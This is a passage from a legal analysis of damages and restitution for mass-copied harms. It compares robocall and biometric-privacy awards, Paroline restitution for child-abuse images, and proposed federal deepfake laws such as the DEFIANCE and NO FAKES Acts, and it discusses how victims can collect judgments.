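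This test has done little to protect individual defendants. The Eighth Circuit, which accepted damages of $10 a call against the film's promoters, had earlier restored the $222,000 award against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, at $9,250 a song. Her total was far smaller than $1.6 billion but much harder for her to pay. A judge who followed both decisions might well let a $200,000 award stand against the man who sent the fake video to 40 group chats, while cutting a far larger award against a platform.

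### Companies with something to lose

Facebook is the best-known company to change its conduct after a suit of this kind. Illinois users sued in 2015 over its use of face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photos. The class had about 6.9 million members, so even at $1,000 a person the company risked $6.9 billion. In 2020 it agreed to pay $550 million, then raised the sum to $650 million after the judge objected that it was too low. He approved the settlement in February 2021. That November the company, by then called Meta, said it would shut the system down everywhere and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

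Meta attributed the withdrawal to growing public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It had already made the feature optional worldwide in 2019, the year it accepted a $5 billion privacy penalty from the Federal Trade Commission. The Illinois lawsuit was therefore one of several pressures, but it had just cost Meta $650 million and gave the company good reason to expect more suits. In 2024 Meta began using face recognition again, to detect advertisements that misused celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts.

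Other companies' decisions to withhold products from Illinois are clearer evidence, because the same products were available in neighbouring states. Sony does not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises its owner's face, in Illinois. When Google released a feature in 2018 that matched people's selfies to paintings, it left out Illinois and Texas, which has its own biometric law. Apart from those laws, Google had no obvious reason to offer the feature in Indiana but not in Illinois.

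None of this shows that counting every scan made the difference. All these decisions came before the 2023 ruling against White Castle, when nobody knew whether courts would count that way, and Facebook already risked owing billions with one award per person. Even after the 2024 limit, defence lawyers Duffy and colleagues still tell employers to check which systems collect biometric data, get written consent first, and consider dropping scanners that aren't worth the trouble. A fixed sum per victim seems to have been enough to deter solvent companies when there were many victims.

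A deepfake usually has one victim, though. With one award per person, a platform would owe the same few thousand dollars whether ten people saw the video or ten million. That sum would matter to a large company only if many victims sued. The Illinois cases therefore support per-victim damages more clearly against a site that hosts fake nudes of thousands of women than against one that lets a single video spread widely.

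The companies were also slow to respond. White Castle scanned fingerprints for a decade before Cothron sued, and Facebook introduced its tagging feature after Illinois passed the law. Damages of $500 per call had been law for more than twenty years when ViSalus began its campaign. Companies seem to react once lawsuits are common enough for their lawyers to warn them, much as music fans reacted to headlines.

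### Callers who do not pay

Damages of $500 a call have done little to deter robocallers who hide, work from abroad, or close one company and open another. The law has been in force since the early 1990s, but Americans still received about 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, down from 58.5 billion in 2019, according to estimates by YouMail, which makes call-blocking software. The 2024 figure is more than 150 calls per person. These totals include lawful reminders from pharmacies and schools, and there might have been more illegal calls without the law.

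Regulators do little better at collecting. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, about three cents per thousand dollars. At that rate, raising the fine per call would do little to deter robocallers.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a deepfake robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, had the voice made, and chose a well-known local Democrat's number to appear as the caller ID. When the FCC fined him $6 million that September for disguising the source of the calls, its chairwoman said "we will find you and you will pay", according to NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024).

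Kramer was neither anonymous nor abroad, so his victims could sue him, unlike most victims, who cannot identify or reach the person responsible. A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued him, partly under the robocall law, and when he did not appear, the judge entered a default judgment of $7,500 for each voter. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that he refused to pay either the $22,500 or his FCC fine. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million, a sixth of Kramer's fine, although he had devised the scheme and it had only transmitted the calls.

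Cutting off robocalls has worked better than fining the callers. An international ring made billions of calls offering fake car warranties. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying its traffic, and the agency says those calls fell by 99 percent. The FCC did not fine the ring until August 2023, so the fine of nearly $300 million cannot explain the drop. The callers may have moved on to other scams. Even so, a site that blocks every copy of a deepfake, the equivalent of that order, would help the victim more than a judgment against someone who will never pay it.

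### A deepfake copied a million times

When the instances run into the thousands or millions, someone has usually stepped in to reduce the total.

| Case | Total if every instance counts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Film promotion, 3.2 million calls | $1.6 billion | Judge cut it to $32 million |
| ViSalus, 1,850,440 calls | $925 million | Appeals court sent it back; judge expected claims of $139 million or less |
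| White Castle, up to 9,500 workers | More than $17 billion | Legislature changed the law; company settled for about $9.4 million |
| One truck driver, 1,500 scans | $7.5 million | Appeals court applied the new limit, leaving $5,000 |

Without its cap, the NO FAKES Act would make an uncooperative platform owe $5 billion for a million copies of a fake video. Some of the Ninth Circuit's factors would help the victim, because ignoring notices about a fake nude is worse than omitting a written disclosure. But the first factor is the amount each plaintiff receives, and one victim would receive all $5 billion, whereas Wakefield stood to get $2,000. A judge would almost certainly reduce the award, but nobody could predict by how much.

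That uncertainty affects both sides. Klotz argues that the threat of huge awards pressures defendants to settle even when they did little harm. For victims, the risk is that a rich defendant can spend years appealing a total that the court is likely to cut anyway. ViSalus was still contesting the damages nearly five years after the verdict.

Judges might have one less reason to cut a damages award for deepfakes than for robocalls. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages* objects to making a few people pay for everyone who escapes, and also to adding up trivial harms to many people until they outweigh one person's livelihood. The second objection applies to robocalls, which annoy each person for a moment. A million copies of a fake nude, however, all harm the same woman, who may lose her job over them. The objection would still protect an individual sharer from ruin, but it would do little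 to protect a platform.

The bill's $750,000 cap makes the total predictable, but copies after the 150th add nothing to it. In class actions under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law, Congress instead capped the total at $1 million or 1 percent of the defendant's net worth, whichever is less. A deepfake law could use only the percentage, so that the cap rose with the platform's net worth.

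Congress could also keep charging for copies after the 150th, but at a lower rate. If the first 150 copies cost $5,000 each and each later copy cost $10, the rate the Eighth Circuit accepted for the film calls, a million copies would cost about $10.7 million. That is far below the $100 million of harm assumed earlier, but a platform would still save money by stopping the video at 10,000 copies, when it would owe about $850,000. An award of $10.7 million would also be easier to defend in court than one of $5 billion. No such schedule would help against Kramer, who refused to pay even $22,500.

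## Paroline v. United States: dividing one victim's loss among thousands

A judge who awards a fixed sum per copy does not have to work out how much harm each sharer did, but judges in American child pornography cases have had to try. Since 1994, federal law has required people convicted of these crimes to pay restitution, money owed to the victim as part of the sentence. Congress told judges to order payment of "the full amount of the victim's losses" but did not explain how to divide a loss that thousands of strangers caused together.

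The leading case concerned a woman whom the courts call Amy. Her uncle sexually abused her when she was eight and nine and made images of the abuse. He went to prison and had to pay about $6,000. By 1999 her therapist thought she was "back to normal", but at 17 she learned that people were trading the images online. By 2014 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that helps police identify victims, had received more than 70,000 images of her, according to *Taking Child Pornography Seriously by Improving Restitution for Victims* (Jipping and Marsh, 2025), which Amy's lawyer, Marsh, co-wrote.

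In 2009 Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 images of child pornography, two of which showed Amy, and he received a two-year sentence. Amy sought close to $3.4 million from him, made up of nearly $3 million for lost income and about $500,000 for treatment. Both sides agreed that she did not know who he was and that none of her losses came from learning about him.

### The whole loss, nothing or a share

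The trial judge awarded Amy nothing, but an appeals court then held that Paroline owed her for all of her losses. The Supreme Court rejected both answers by five votes to four in *Paroline v. United States* (2014).

The case for awarding Amy nothing starts from the usual rule that a defendant pays only for harm that would not have happened without him. If Paroline had never downloaded the images, thousands of other people would still have had them, and Amy's therapy would have cost the same. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two colleagues, agreed that she deserved restitution. But he read the law as requiring prosecutors to prove how much loss each offender had caused, which nobody could do, and he thought an arbitrary figure was "not good enough for the criminal law". He wanted Congress to rewrite the statute. The weakness of this position is that no offender would have to pay restitution,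 because there are so many of them.

Civil courts have long had a way around that problem. If three people push a car off a cliff, each counts as a cause, even if any two of them could have moved it. Amy's lawyers argued that each possessor was likewise a cause of her whole loss and owed all of it, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed in a separate dissent. Under this rule, called joint and several liability, the victim can collect from whichever wrongdoers have money, so they, rather than the victim, cover the share of those who can't pay.

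Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, thought it went too far to make Paroline pay Amy's whole loss. There might be tens of thousands of other offenders, most of whom he had never met, and he would have had no clear legal right to recover their shares from them. A bill for millions might also violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. And if Amy collected everything from a few rich offenders, the rest would pay nothing and so learn no lesson. Sotomayor would have let a rich defendant pay by instalments, perhaps $56,000 a year over Amy's next 60 years, with other offenders' payments reducing what he owed.

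The majority held that a defendant must pay according to his "relative role" in causing the loss. The judge first estimates the victim's total loss from the trade in her images. The judge then considers whether the defendant distributed the images or helped make them, how many he had, how many other offenders have been, or are likely to be, convicted, and how many offenders there are in total. The Court called these factors "rough guideposts" and declined to turn them into a formula. It said the award against a possessor like Paroline should be neither severe nor token.

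### Whom to count

Roberts pointed out that Paroline's true proportional share would be only $47, because Amy's own lawyers estimated that he was one of 71,000 offenders.

A judge who divides the loss only among the people courts will ever convict gets a much larger figure for each. If courts convicted 1,000 of the 71,000, each would owe $3,400. This amounts to dividing each offender's harm by his chance of having to pay. Bracha and Syed's fairness objection therefore applies, since each convicted person pays for 70 who escaped. Roberts raised a similar objection, that one man's relative role could be measured only against the total number of offenders.

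Some judges have nevertheless divided losses roughly this way. Jipping and Marsh describe one who counted the 500 people already convicted over images of another victim, known as Vicky, guessed that the number would double, and ordered the defendant to pay a thousandth of her loss. By 2016, 830 people had been convicted, and another judge doubled that number. Under this method, each new conviction reduces what the next offender owes. Amy's estimated $47 is worse in this respect, because an offender owes less the more widely the images spread. A fixed sum per copy does not shrink as the number of offenders grows.

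Other courts used no formula. In *United States of America v. Michael M. Monzel* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld a $7,500 award nearly ten years after Monzel's 2009 guilty plea. His collection included one image of Amy, and he argued that he owed her $100. The trial judge first awarded $5,000, then nothing, and finally, after *Paroline*, $7,500. By then the judge had put Amy's total loss at $3,243,195 and knew of 197 earlier restitution orders. Splitting the loss equally among those offenders and Monzel would have made his share about $16,400, but the judge thought his role was minor.

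Bhatty (2019), in *Navigating Paroline's Wake*, found that awards ranged from tens of dollars to millions and that courts calculated them by inconsistent methods or none. An offender could hardly have predicted what he would owe. Some large awards survived *Paroline*. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit upheld $58,415 for a victim known as Andy against a man who had carried images across the Canadian border.

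### Three thousand dollars each

Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill in 2015 to make each offender liable for the whole loss, with a right to recover from the others. The Senate passed it unanimously, but the Justice Department opposed that approach, and the bill did not become law. Congress' *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018* (2018) instead kept the relative-role test and added a minimum. Anyone convicted of trafficking in the images, which the law defines to include possessing them, owes each victim at least $3,000. Offenders' liability ends once the victim has recovered her full loss.

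The minimum applies per victim, much as copyright damages apply per work. In one Fifth Circuit (2025) case, a man had to pay $3,000 to each victim who claimed, a total of $54,000. Judges can go higher, and the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America versus Moises Abraham Sotelo* (2025) confirmed that they should use the *Paroline* factors to decide. Many awards stay near the minimum, though. Another Fifth Circuit (2025) ruling lists average past awards of $3,259.52 and $3,803.21 for two frequent claimants.

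The 2018 law also lets a victim take a single payment from a public fund. The payment began at $35,000 and rises with inflation. The Justice Department's *Defined Monetary Assistance Victims Reserve* gives the amount for 2026 as $45,969. The money comes from extra charges on convicted offenders, up to $17,000 for possession and $50,000 for production. The reserve can hold up to $10 million, enough to pay about 217 people at the 2026 rate. The victim does not have to wait for a particular offender to pay, but a federal court must have convicted somebody of trafficking in her images. A victim who has already collected more than the payment amount in restitution cannot claim it.

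Section 2255 of the federal criminal code also lets someone victimized in this way as a child sue the offender for $150,000 without proving how much she lost. Sotomayor had cited that sum as a model when she suggested that Congress set minimum amounts for restitution.

Each way of dividing a $3.4 million loss requires a different number of people to pay.

| Rule | One possessor owes | Payers needed |
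|---|---|---|
| Whole loss from each offender | $3.4 million | 1, if he is rich |
| Civil claim under section 2255 | $150,000 | 23 |
| Relative role, at Monzel's figure | $7,500 | 454 |
| Minimum under the 2018 law | $3,000 | 1,134 |
| Equal share among 71,000 offenders | $47 | All of them |
| Only losses traceable to him | Nothing | Cannot be covered |

Finding 1,134 payers for one victim would be hard. Federal courts sentenced 1,432 people for child pornography offences against all victims combined in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Child Pornography Offenses*. Even Vicky's 830 offenders, an unusually large number, would have paid only about $2.5 million at $3,000 each. If one offender in ten paid, covering Amy's loss would take 11,340 convictions. That is about eight years of all federal sentences for these crimes, and every offender would need to have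 had a picture of her. The $3,000 also loses value each year because Congress did not tie it to inflation. Jipping and Marsh calculated that, adjusted for inflation, it would have been almost $3,900 by 2025.

### What victims have received

Prison Legal News' *Supreme Court Vacates $3.4 Million Child Porn Restitution* reported that Amy had received more than $1.75 million, about half of her loss. One defendant paid $1.2 million of it. Courts had made 182 awards to her by December 2013, so the remaining $550,000 or so averaged about $3,000 for each of the others. She got most of her money because one offender happened to be rich and owed a great deal. Joint and several liability makes that outcome possible, and the majority in *Paroline* wanted to avoid it.

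Vicky's case followed a similar pattern. John T. Floyd's *The Vicki Series Continues to Secure Disparate Restitution Awards*, from a defence law firm, counted $9.1 million in restitution ordered, though not necessarily paid, in 530 cases by January 2015. KSL's *Child porn victim to receive $500K in restitution* reported that a Utah judge ordered a distributor to pay $583,955, the part of a $1.3 million loss that other offenders had not yet covered. The others had therefore paid roughly $700,000, or about $1,500 for each of the 477 cases in which investigators had found her images. Her lawyer said most collections were small but an occasional defendant had significant assets.

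Victims are now much more likely to get an order. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Fine and Restitution by Type of Crime* shows that courts ordered 969 of the 1,432 offenders in fiscal 2025, or 68 percent, to pay restitution. The median order was $20,500 per offender, often shared among several victims. Jipping and Marsh calculate that 91 percent of offenders owed no restitution in the three years after *Paroline*, compared with 35 percent in the six years after the 2018 law. The commission warns in its *2025 Sourcebook* against some comparisons across 2018, when it moved cases of producing the images into another category. The change looks too large for that to explain all of it. A fixed minimum seems to have made it much easier for judges to order restitution.

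Collection is weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Restitution in Federal Criminal Cases* estimates that nine-tenths of federal restitution will never be collected because offenders cannot pay. In 2018, Congress's auditors put the unpaid total at $110 billion and considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. These totals are a poor guide to whether a $3,000 debt will be paid, though. Fraud and theft accounted for $21.9 billion of the $25.5 billion that courts ordered in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and many of those debts are far more than almost anyone could pay. An ordinary wage earner can pay $3,000 over a few years, but a long prison sentence delays the payments and makes a good job harder to find afterwards. *Criminal Restitution Fails Defendants, Victims, Report Says* (Lowrey, 2025) adds that people with unpaid restitution face restrictions that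 can make it harder to earn the money.

### Ten years in prison and $3,000

Hardly anyone who trades these images can be taking restitution into account. Of those sentenced in fiscal 2025, 99 percent went to prison, for an average of almost ten years. Those convicted only of possession averaged nearly seven years. If the threat of such sentences has not ended the trade, an extra $3,000 in restitution is unlikely to do so.

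Jipping and Marsh, who want more restitution, judge the 2018 law by how many offenders owe money and how much, and offer no evidence that fewer people now trade the images. Sentencing figures don't show whether trading has fallen either, because they count only people who were caught. The number sentenced rose 18 percent from fiscal 2021 to 2025, but all of the increase came in the first year. The law also took effect nationwide, so researchers have no obvious comparison group, such as Norway and Finland were for Sweden's file-sharing law.

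The Supreme Court said restitution was meant to compensate victims and to make offenders see that they had hurt a real person, which is different from deterring a casual resharer of a deepfake. The resharer may face no realistic risk of prison, so a $3,000 bill could be the largest threat he has to consider. The child pornography cases do not show that such a bill would fail to stop him.

### What changes when the victim has to sue

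Investigators and government lawyers do much of the work of getting money for victims like Amy. In Sotelo's case, investigators sent the files from his phone to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which compared their digital fingerprints with those of known images. Eight victims then submitted claims, and prosecutors asked the judge for the money. Government lawyers can place a claim on an offender's property for 20 years and take part of his wages. A woman suing over a deepfake would have to identify the sharers, prove her case against each and collect the money herself. Federal child pornography law also covers images altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct, so a schoolgirl in a fake nude may get the government's help, while an adult victim must usually rely on a civil claim.

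Making people pay only after a conviction protects the innocent from, for example, a $3,000 demand because a flatmate used their internet connection. But it reaches few people. Strike 3's lawsuits in 2025 outnumbered federal child pornography sentences by nearly three to one. A civil deepfake law could likewise put far more sharers at risk of having to pay than prosecution can.

Even when the police do the searching, collecting small sums from many people is hard on the victim. The government notifies her when it prosecutes somebody who had her images, unless she opts out. One of the women who claimed against Sotelo wanted the money for therapy and signed up for the notices. "Once the number of notifications hit 200, I broke down," she said. A deepfake victim who sued each sharer separately would go through something similar and also have to pay her own lawyer.

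The rule that payments stop once the victim has recovered her loss could work for deepfakes. At the $100 a share assumed earlier, the 5,040 shares of the fake video did $504,000 of harm, which 168 people paying $3,000 each would cover. Under this rule, the 5,000 resharers could not owe $25 million between them, as they could under the NO FAKES Act. The victim would have to prove her total loss only once, because she could use the same figure against every later defendant. But the 169th sharer would owe nothing, however many copies he sent.

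## Suing over intimate deepfakes, and collecting the money

Prosecutors seldom collect money for an adult shown in a fake nude, so she has to sue for it. Since October 2022, federal law has let people sue over intimate images of them shared without their consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, the defendant is liable if he knew that the person in the image had not consented, or recklessly ignored whether she had. The victim can claim either her actual losses or $150,000 in liquidated damages, which in intimate-image laws means a single fixed sum in place of a proven loss. The court can also order the defendant to pay her legal fees.

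Disclosing an image includes transferring it or making it accessible, so sending one to a private group chat should count. It is doubtful that this would count under the NO FAKES Act. The law exempts images that people share in good faith with the police, in court or for medical treatment, as well as disclosures on matters of public concern. It also excludes most commercial pornography.

*Aaron v. Ferrell*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, concerned a real video. Lakeshia Aaron had sent a man she was seeing a video of herself dancing naked. Teresa Ferrell, another woman he was involved with, found it on his phone and, the judge concluded, posted it in a Facebook group chat. Aaron asked for the flat $150,000 instead of her actual losses. Ferrell denied sharing anything, and no witness produced a screenshot, so the judge had to decide whom to believe. He ruled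 for Aaron in July 2025, two years after she sued. A flat sum suited the case because Aaron could not have shown how many people received the video, and with per-copy damages she might have proved only one copy.

Victims will struggle to use this law against platforms, which for now leaves them with suing the people who post the images. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from most liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A plaintiff in Texas sued the social network X over a user's post and argued that intimate images are intellectual property. In February 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument, reasoning that the exception covers only claims under intellectual property laws, whereas this law protects privacy, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

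### A face on somebody else's body

It is unsettled whether the 2022 law covers deepfakes. It protects a person "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the image, if viewers can identify her, for instance by her face. A face is part of a body, so a woman whose face was pasted onto a nude stranger can argue that the law protects her. But the image must also show the nudity or sexual conduct of an identifiable individual, and in a face swap the naked body belongs to somebody else. Images from apps that undress a clothed photograph are even harder to classify, because the app keeps the woman's pose but invents the nudity.

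Courts may read such older wording narrowly. In October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's child pornography law did not cover AI-made nudes of real children until legislators amended it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025). The accused, a young teenager, had allegedly combined pictures of three classmates with computer-generated nudity. Judges read criminal laws more strictly than civil ones, so a federal judge could still side with a deepfake victim who claims $150,000.

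U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would remove the doubt by adding deepfakes to the 2022 law. It covers any intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. A label saying the image is fake would be no defence. The victim could sue anyone who knowingly shared the image, made it or kept it in order to share it, or asked for it and received it. She could also sue someone who made it and never meant to show it to anyone, if he knew or recklessly ignored that making it was likely to harm her. The NO FAKES Act would not let her sue that person.

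These defendants are liable only if they knew of her lack of consent or recklessly ignored it. A resharer could not escape liability by promptly deleting the video once he learned the truth, though he could under the NO FAKES Act. Half believing that the video was real would not help him much either, because the 2022 law already covers sharing a real intimate video without consent.

A victim would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later, so a girl whose classmate faked a picture of her at 13 would have until at least 28. The current law sets no deadline, so the general four-year limit for federal claims applies. Congress acknowledges in the bill's findings that victims may be unable to learn who made an image, but the bill does not provide for a clerk's subpoena like the one in the NO FAKES Act. A victim who had only an account name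 would still need to file a John Doe suit.

The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026. The House had not voted by December 2, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, which lists eight members on record in favour and none against. Paris Hilton, the television personality, visited the Capitol in November to lobby for a House vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future blames the House leadership for not scheduling one (*Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*). Like the NO FAKES Act, the bill lapses if this Congress ends in January without passing it.

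In 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis objected that under an earlier version of the bill, platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The Texas ruling makes that less likely, since the bill amends the same privacy law and states that it does not expand intellectual property law.

### One sum, however many copies

The DEFIANCE Act keeps the $150,000 and raises it to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the victim. Neither sum grows with the number of copies, so a man who shares a fake video once owes as much as he would if he also sent it to 39 more group chats.

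California's law on sexual deepfakes uses a range of damages borrowed from copyright law. Since legislators raised the amounts in 2025, a victim can claim between $1,500 and $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. That maximum matches the DEFIANCE Act's, but California's can multiply with the number of images. Another bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, H.R. 1204, would set damages at $150,000 for each intimate image "captured" of the victim. The word "captured" fits hidden cameras better than deepfakes, but the bill shows how the same sum would add up if it were counted per image.

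| Rule | One video sent to 40 group chats | 20 pictures, each posted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 law, if it covers deepfakes | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| DEFIANCE Act | $150,000 or $250,000 | $150,000 or $250,000 |
| H.R. 1204's count | $150,000 | $3 million |
| California | $1,500 to $250,000 | $30,000 to $5 million |
| NO FAKES Act | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| $1,000 per copy | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The two federal figures for 20 pictures are based on the natural reading of the laws, which each set one sum and do not mention the number of images. A plaintiff could still argue that each picture supports a separate claim.

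Other people's actions can still raise the damages in one way. The $250,000 applies if the defendant's conduct directly caused harassment or stalking "by any person", so a man who posts a fake nude with the victim's name and employer, and thereby leads strangers to harass her, would owe $100,000 more. This ties what he owes more closely to the harm than a count of shares would, because a few viewers who turn up at her office can hurt her more than 10,000 who scroll past.

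The sum does multiply with the number of defendants. If all 5,000 resharers in the earlier example were liable, they would together owe $750 million for a video that did $504,000 of harm. The bill has no rule like the restitution rule that stops payments once the victim has recovered her loss. A lawyer could threaten to sue anyone who forwarded the clip once for $150,000, thirty times the NO FAKES sum, plus fees.

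### Large awards, small prospects

The best-known award for spreading intimate images involved real pictures, not AI-generated ones. In 2023 a Houston-area jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman known in court as D.L., who accused her former boyfriend, Marques Jackson, of posting intimate pictures of her on social media and pornography sites and sending the links to her friends and family. Her lawyer said the judgment was "unlikely to be recovered" but hoped its size would deter others, according to CBS News' *Jury awards Texas woman $1.2 billion in revenge porn case*. The article also mentions awards of $6.45 million to a woman in California and $500,000 to one in Maryland, but does not report that any of the three awards was paid.

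A $1.2 billion judgment probably deters a man no more than a $1.2 million one if he can pay neither. After a jury awarded nearly $1 billion against the broadcaster Alex Jones, who had called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax, the media lawyer Thomas Hentoff told Fortune (2022) that collecting can take years or even decades. He also doubted that the award would discourage others from broadcasting falsehoods. Jones went on attacking his critics on air that week.

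A defendant with assets has more to fear. In 2016 the wrestler Hulk Hogan won about $140 million from the gossip site Gawker, which had published part of a sex tape. The verdict bankrupted the company, and the site closed. Hogan settled for $31 million, about 22 percent of the award.

The rapper Megan Thee Stallion has won one of the few jury awards over a deepfake. In December 2025 a federal jury in Miami found against Milagro Cooper, a blogger known as Milagro Gramz who had promoted a fake sex video of Megan. AllHipHop's *Megan Thee Stallion* breaks the $75,000 verdict into $50,000 for the deepfake, $15,000 for defamation, $8,000 for emotional distress and $2,000 in punitive damages. Megan had testified that she spent $240,000 on therapy. The jury, which heard both sides, thus awarded a third of the federal fixed sum for the deepfake claim.

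Even $75,000 was slow to collect. The judge entered the final figure in May 2026 and postponed the question of legal fees until after any appeal, AllHipHop reported. Cooper asked to delay payment while she appealed, saying it would be a major financial burden (TMZ, *Megan Thee Stallion's Court Rival Says She Can't Afford to Pay $75K*, 2026). *Judge Says Milagro Gramz Must Come Up With Megan Thee Stallion's Money* (Watkins, 2026) reports that she lost that argument in late June, 20 months after Megan sued. *Megan Thee Stallion Wins Defamation Trial* (Lochrie, 2025) noted that Megan's legal fees, for which Cooper is liable under Florida law, were expected to exceed $1 million. A star can advance that much, but most victims would need a lawyer willing to wait for the defendant's money, and that lawyer will first check whether the defendant can pay.

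### From a judgment to a payment

A victim who wins has to identify the defendant's property and then ask the court to let her seize it. She can find out what he owns by questioning him under oath and demanding bank records. State laws protect some property from seizure, typically part of the value of his home, his retirement savings and the tools of his trade.

For most people, future wages are worth more than anything they own. Federal law lets an ordinary creditor take no more than a quarter of a worker's take-home pay, and a few states, including Texas, forbid such deductions for most private debts. Suppose the man who sent the fake video to 40 group chats takes home $800 a week. The victim could collect up to $200 a week, or $10,400 a year, and would need more than 14 years to collect $150,000, even if the debt earned no interest.

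Whether she gets those years depends on bankruptcy law. Bankruptcy wiped out the file sharer Joel Tenenbaum's debt, but a debt for a "willful and malicious injury" can survive. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that the debtor must have intended the injury itself, not just the act that caused it. A victim can win her $150,000 by showing that the defendant recklessly ignored her lack of consent, so her judgment may not establish that he intended to injure her. A default judgment may establish even less about his intent. She also has to object within 60 days of the date set for the creditors' first meeting, or bankruptcy usually erases the debt.

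In the example, a court can reach $10,000 of the man's assets, and that is the most she can collect if bankruptcy cancels his debt. If the debt survives, ten years of deductions bring the total to $114,000. The bankruptcy rule changes what he stands to lose more than tenfold, while raising the damages from $150,000 to $250,000 would not matter until the fourteenth year. However, few people know any of this when they are about to share a video.

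Insurance rarely pays these judgments. Home and renters' policies usually cover a family's liability for accidents but exclude harm the policyholder meant to cause. The exclusion preserves the threat to the wrongdoer but removes the one party that could easily pay. It also gives the victim's lawyer conflicting incentives, because evidence that the defendant was merely careless makes an insurer more likely to pay, while evidence of malice makes the debt more likely to survive bankruptcy.

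Many people who make fake nudes are schoolboys. Victims can generally sue teenagers for deliberate wrongs, but a 14-year-old has no wages to take. His parents are not automatically liable for his debts, but most states make parents pay for a child's deliberate harm, usually up to a modest limit. A victim can also sue them for their own negligence if they knew what he was doing and did nothing. If the Colorado teenager had faced claims under the DEFIANCE Act, the three classmates could have sought $450,000 in total. A judgment of that size could follow a boy into his working life, and some judges might not want that. It could hardly have deterred him unless he had known he could face it and could imagine its effect on his adult life.

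### What small claims have produced

Fixed sums that ordinary people can pay are easier to collect in theory, and the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal for copyright, gives some indication of what happens in practice. It opened in June 2022, hears cases online and charges $100 in filing fees. Two-thirds of claimants represent themselves. The Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs* (2026) covers 1,920 claims up to March 2026. Perlmutter (2026), who heads the Copyright Office, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the total had passed 2,000 by May.

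| What happened | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Board found the claim defective | 787 | 41% |
| The claimant never proved delivery of the papers | 272 | 14% |
| The accused opted out | 168 | 9% |
| The parties settled | 155 | 8% |
| The claimant withdrew | 154 | 8% |
| The Board decided the case | 47 | 2% |

The remaining 340 or so were probably still open. About one claim in ten had ended in a known settlement or a decision.

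According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026), the Copyright Claims Board had decided 43 cases by the end of 2025, 22 of them by default, and awarded damages in 31. The average award was $3,599, close to what file sharers paid to settle, and the largest was $11,000. Defendants who ignored the case owed more on average ($4,361) than those who lost after defending themselves ($2,392). The awards totaled about $112,000, or $66 for every claim filed.

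In a letter published by R Street, a Washington think tank, a coalition of critics compared about $75,000 in "payouts" over two years with the Board's budget of $5.4 million. The Copyright Office replied that this overlooks settlements and the value of having somewhere to bring a claim. It has a point about settlements, since they outnumbered decisions three to one and their amounts are private. The Office also counts people who pay once they learn that the other side could file a claim. If that happens often, the Board does more than its caseload suggests, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

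The critics counted awards, though, and losers may not pay them. The Board cannot enforce its decisions. A winner whose opponent does not pay must get a certified copy of the decision, take it to a federal court for an order, and then collect like any other creditor. By February 2026, winners had asked for that copy in only three cases. Either most losers had paid or most winners had given up, and the Copyright Office thinks many winners may find enforcement not worth the effort. The most common reason to suspect that winners gave up is that 19 of the 31 awards were against people who never answered the claim.

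The process is also slow for a small-claims tribunal. Bricker's *What Does the Report Card from the Copyright Claims Board Tell Us?* gives an average length of 518 days, and Law360's *Copyright Claims Board Called Successful Despite Delays* gives about 20 months for contested cases. Congress had hoped for six to twelve months.

A deepfake board modeled on the Copyright Claims Board would suit a victim who knew the sharer's name and address and wanted a few thousand dollars from him. It would not help her identify an anonymous sharer, because the Copyright Office advised against letting the Board issue subpoenas. It would also limit her to 30 cases a year, a rule meant to stop copyright trolls. The worst limitation for a victim whose video is still online is that the Board cannot order anyone to stop sharing it unless that person agrees to the order.

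### What else a lawsuit can do

Under the 2022 law, a federal judge can order the defendant to stop showing or sharing the image. The judge can issue a temporary order at the start of the case, while most of the damage may still be preventable. The DEFIANCE Act would add orders to delete or destroy the files. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that WashU Law's *Explicit Images* summarizes, already requires platforms to give victims a way to have such images removed, so a deletion order would matter most for copies on phones and hard drives, which platforms can't reach.

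Court orders also work on people with no money, because a judge can fine or jail someone who disobeys. If an ex-boyfriend can't pay damages and keeps reposting a video, the threat of a fine or jail is more effective than another $150,000 of debt. But an order binds only the defendant and those acting with him, so the 5,000 strangers who reshared the video can keep their copies unless the victim sues them too.

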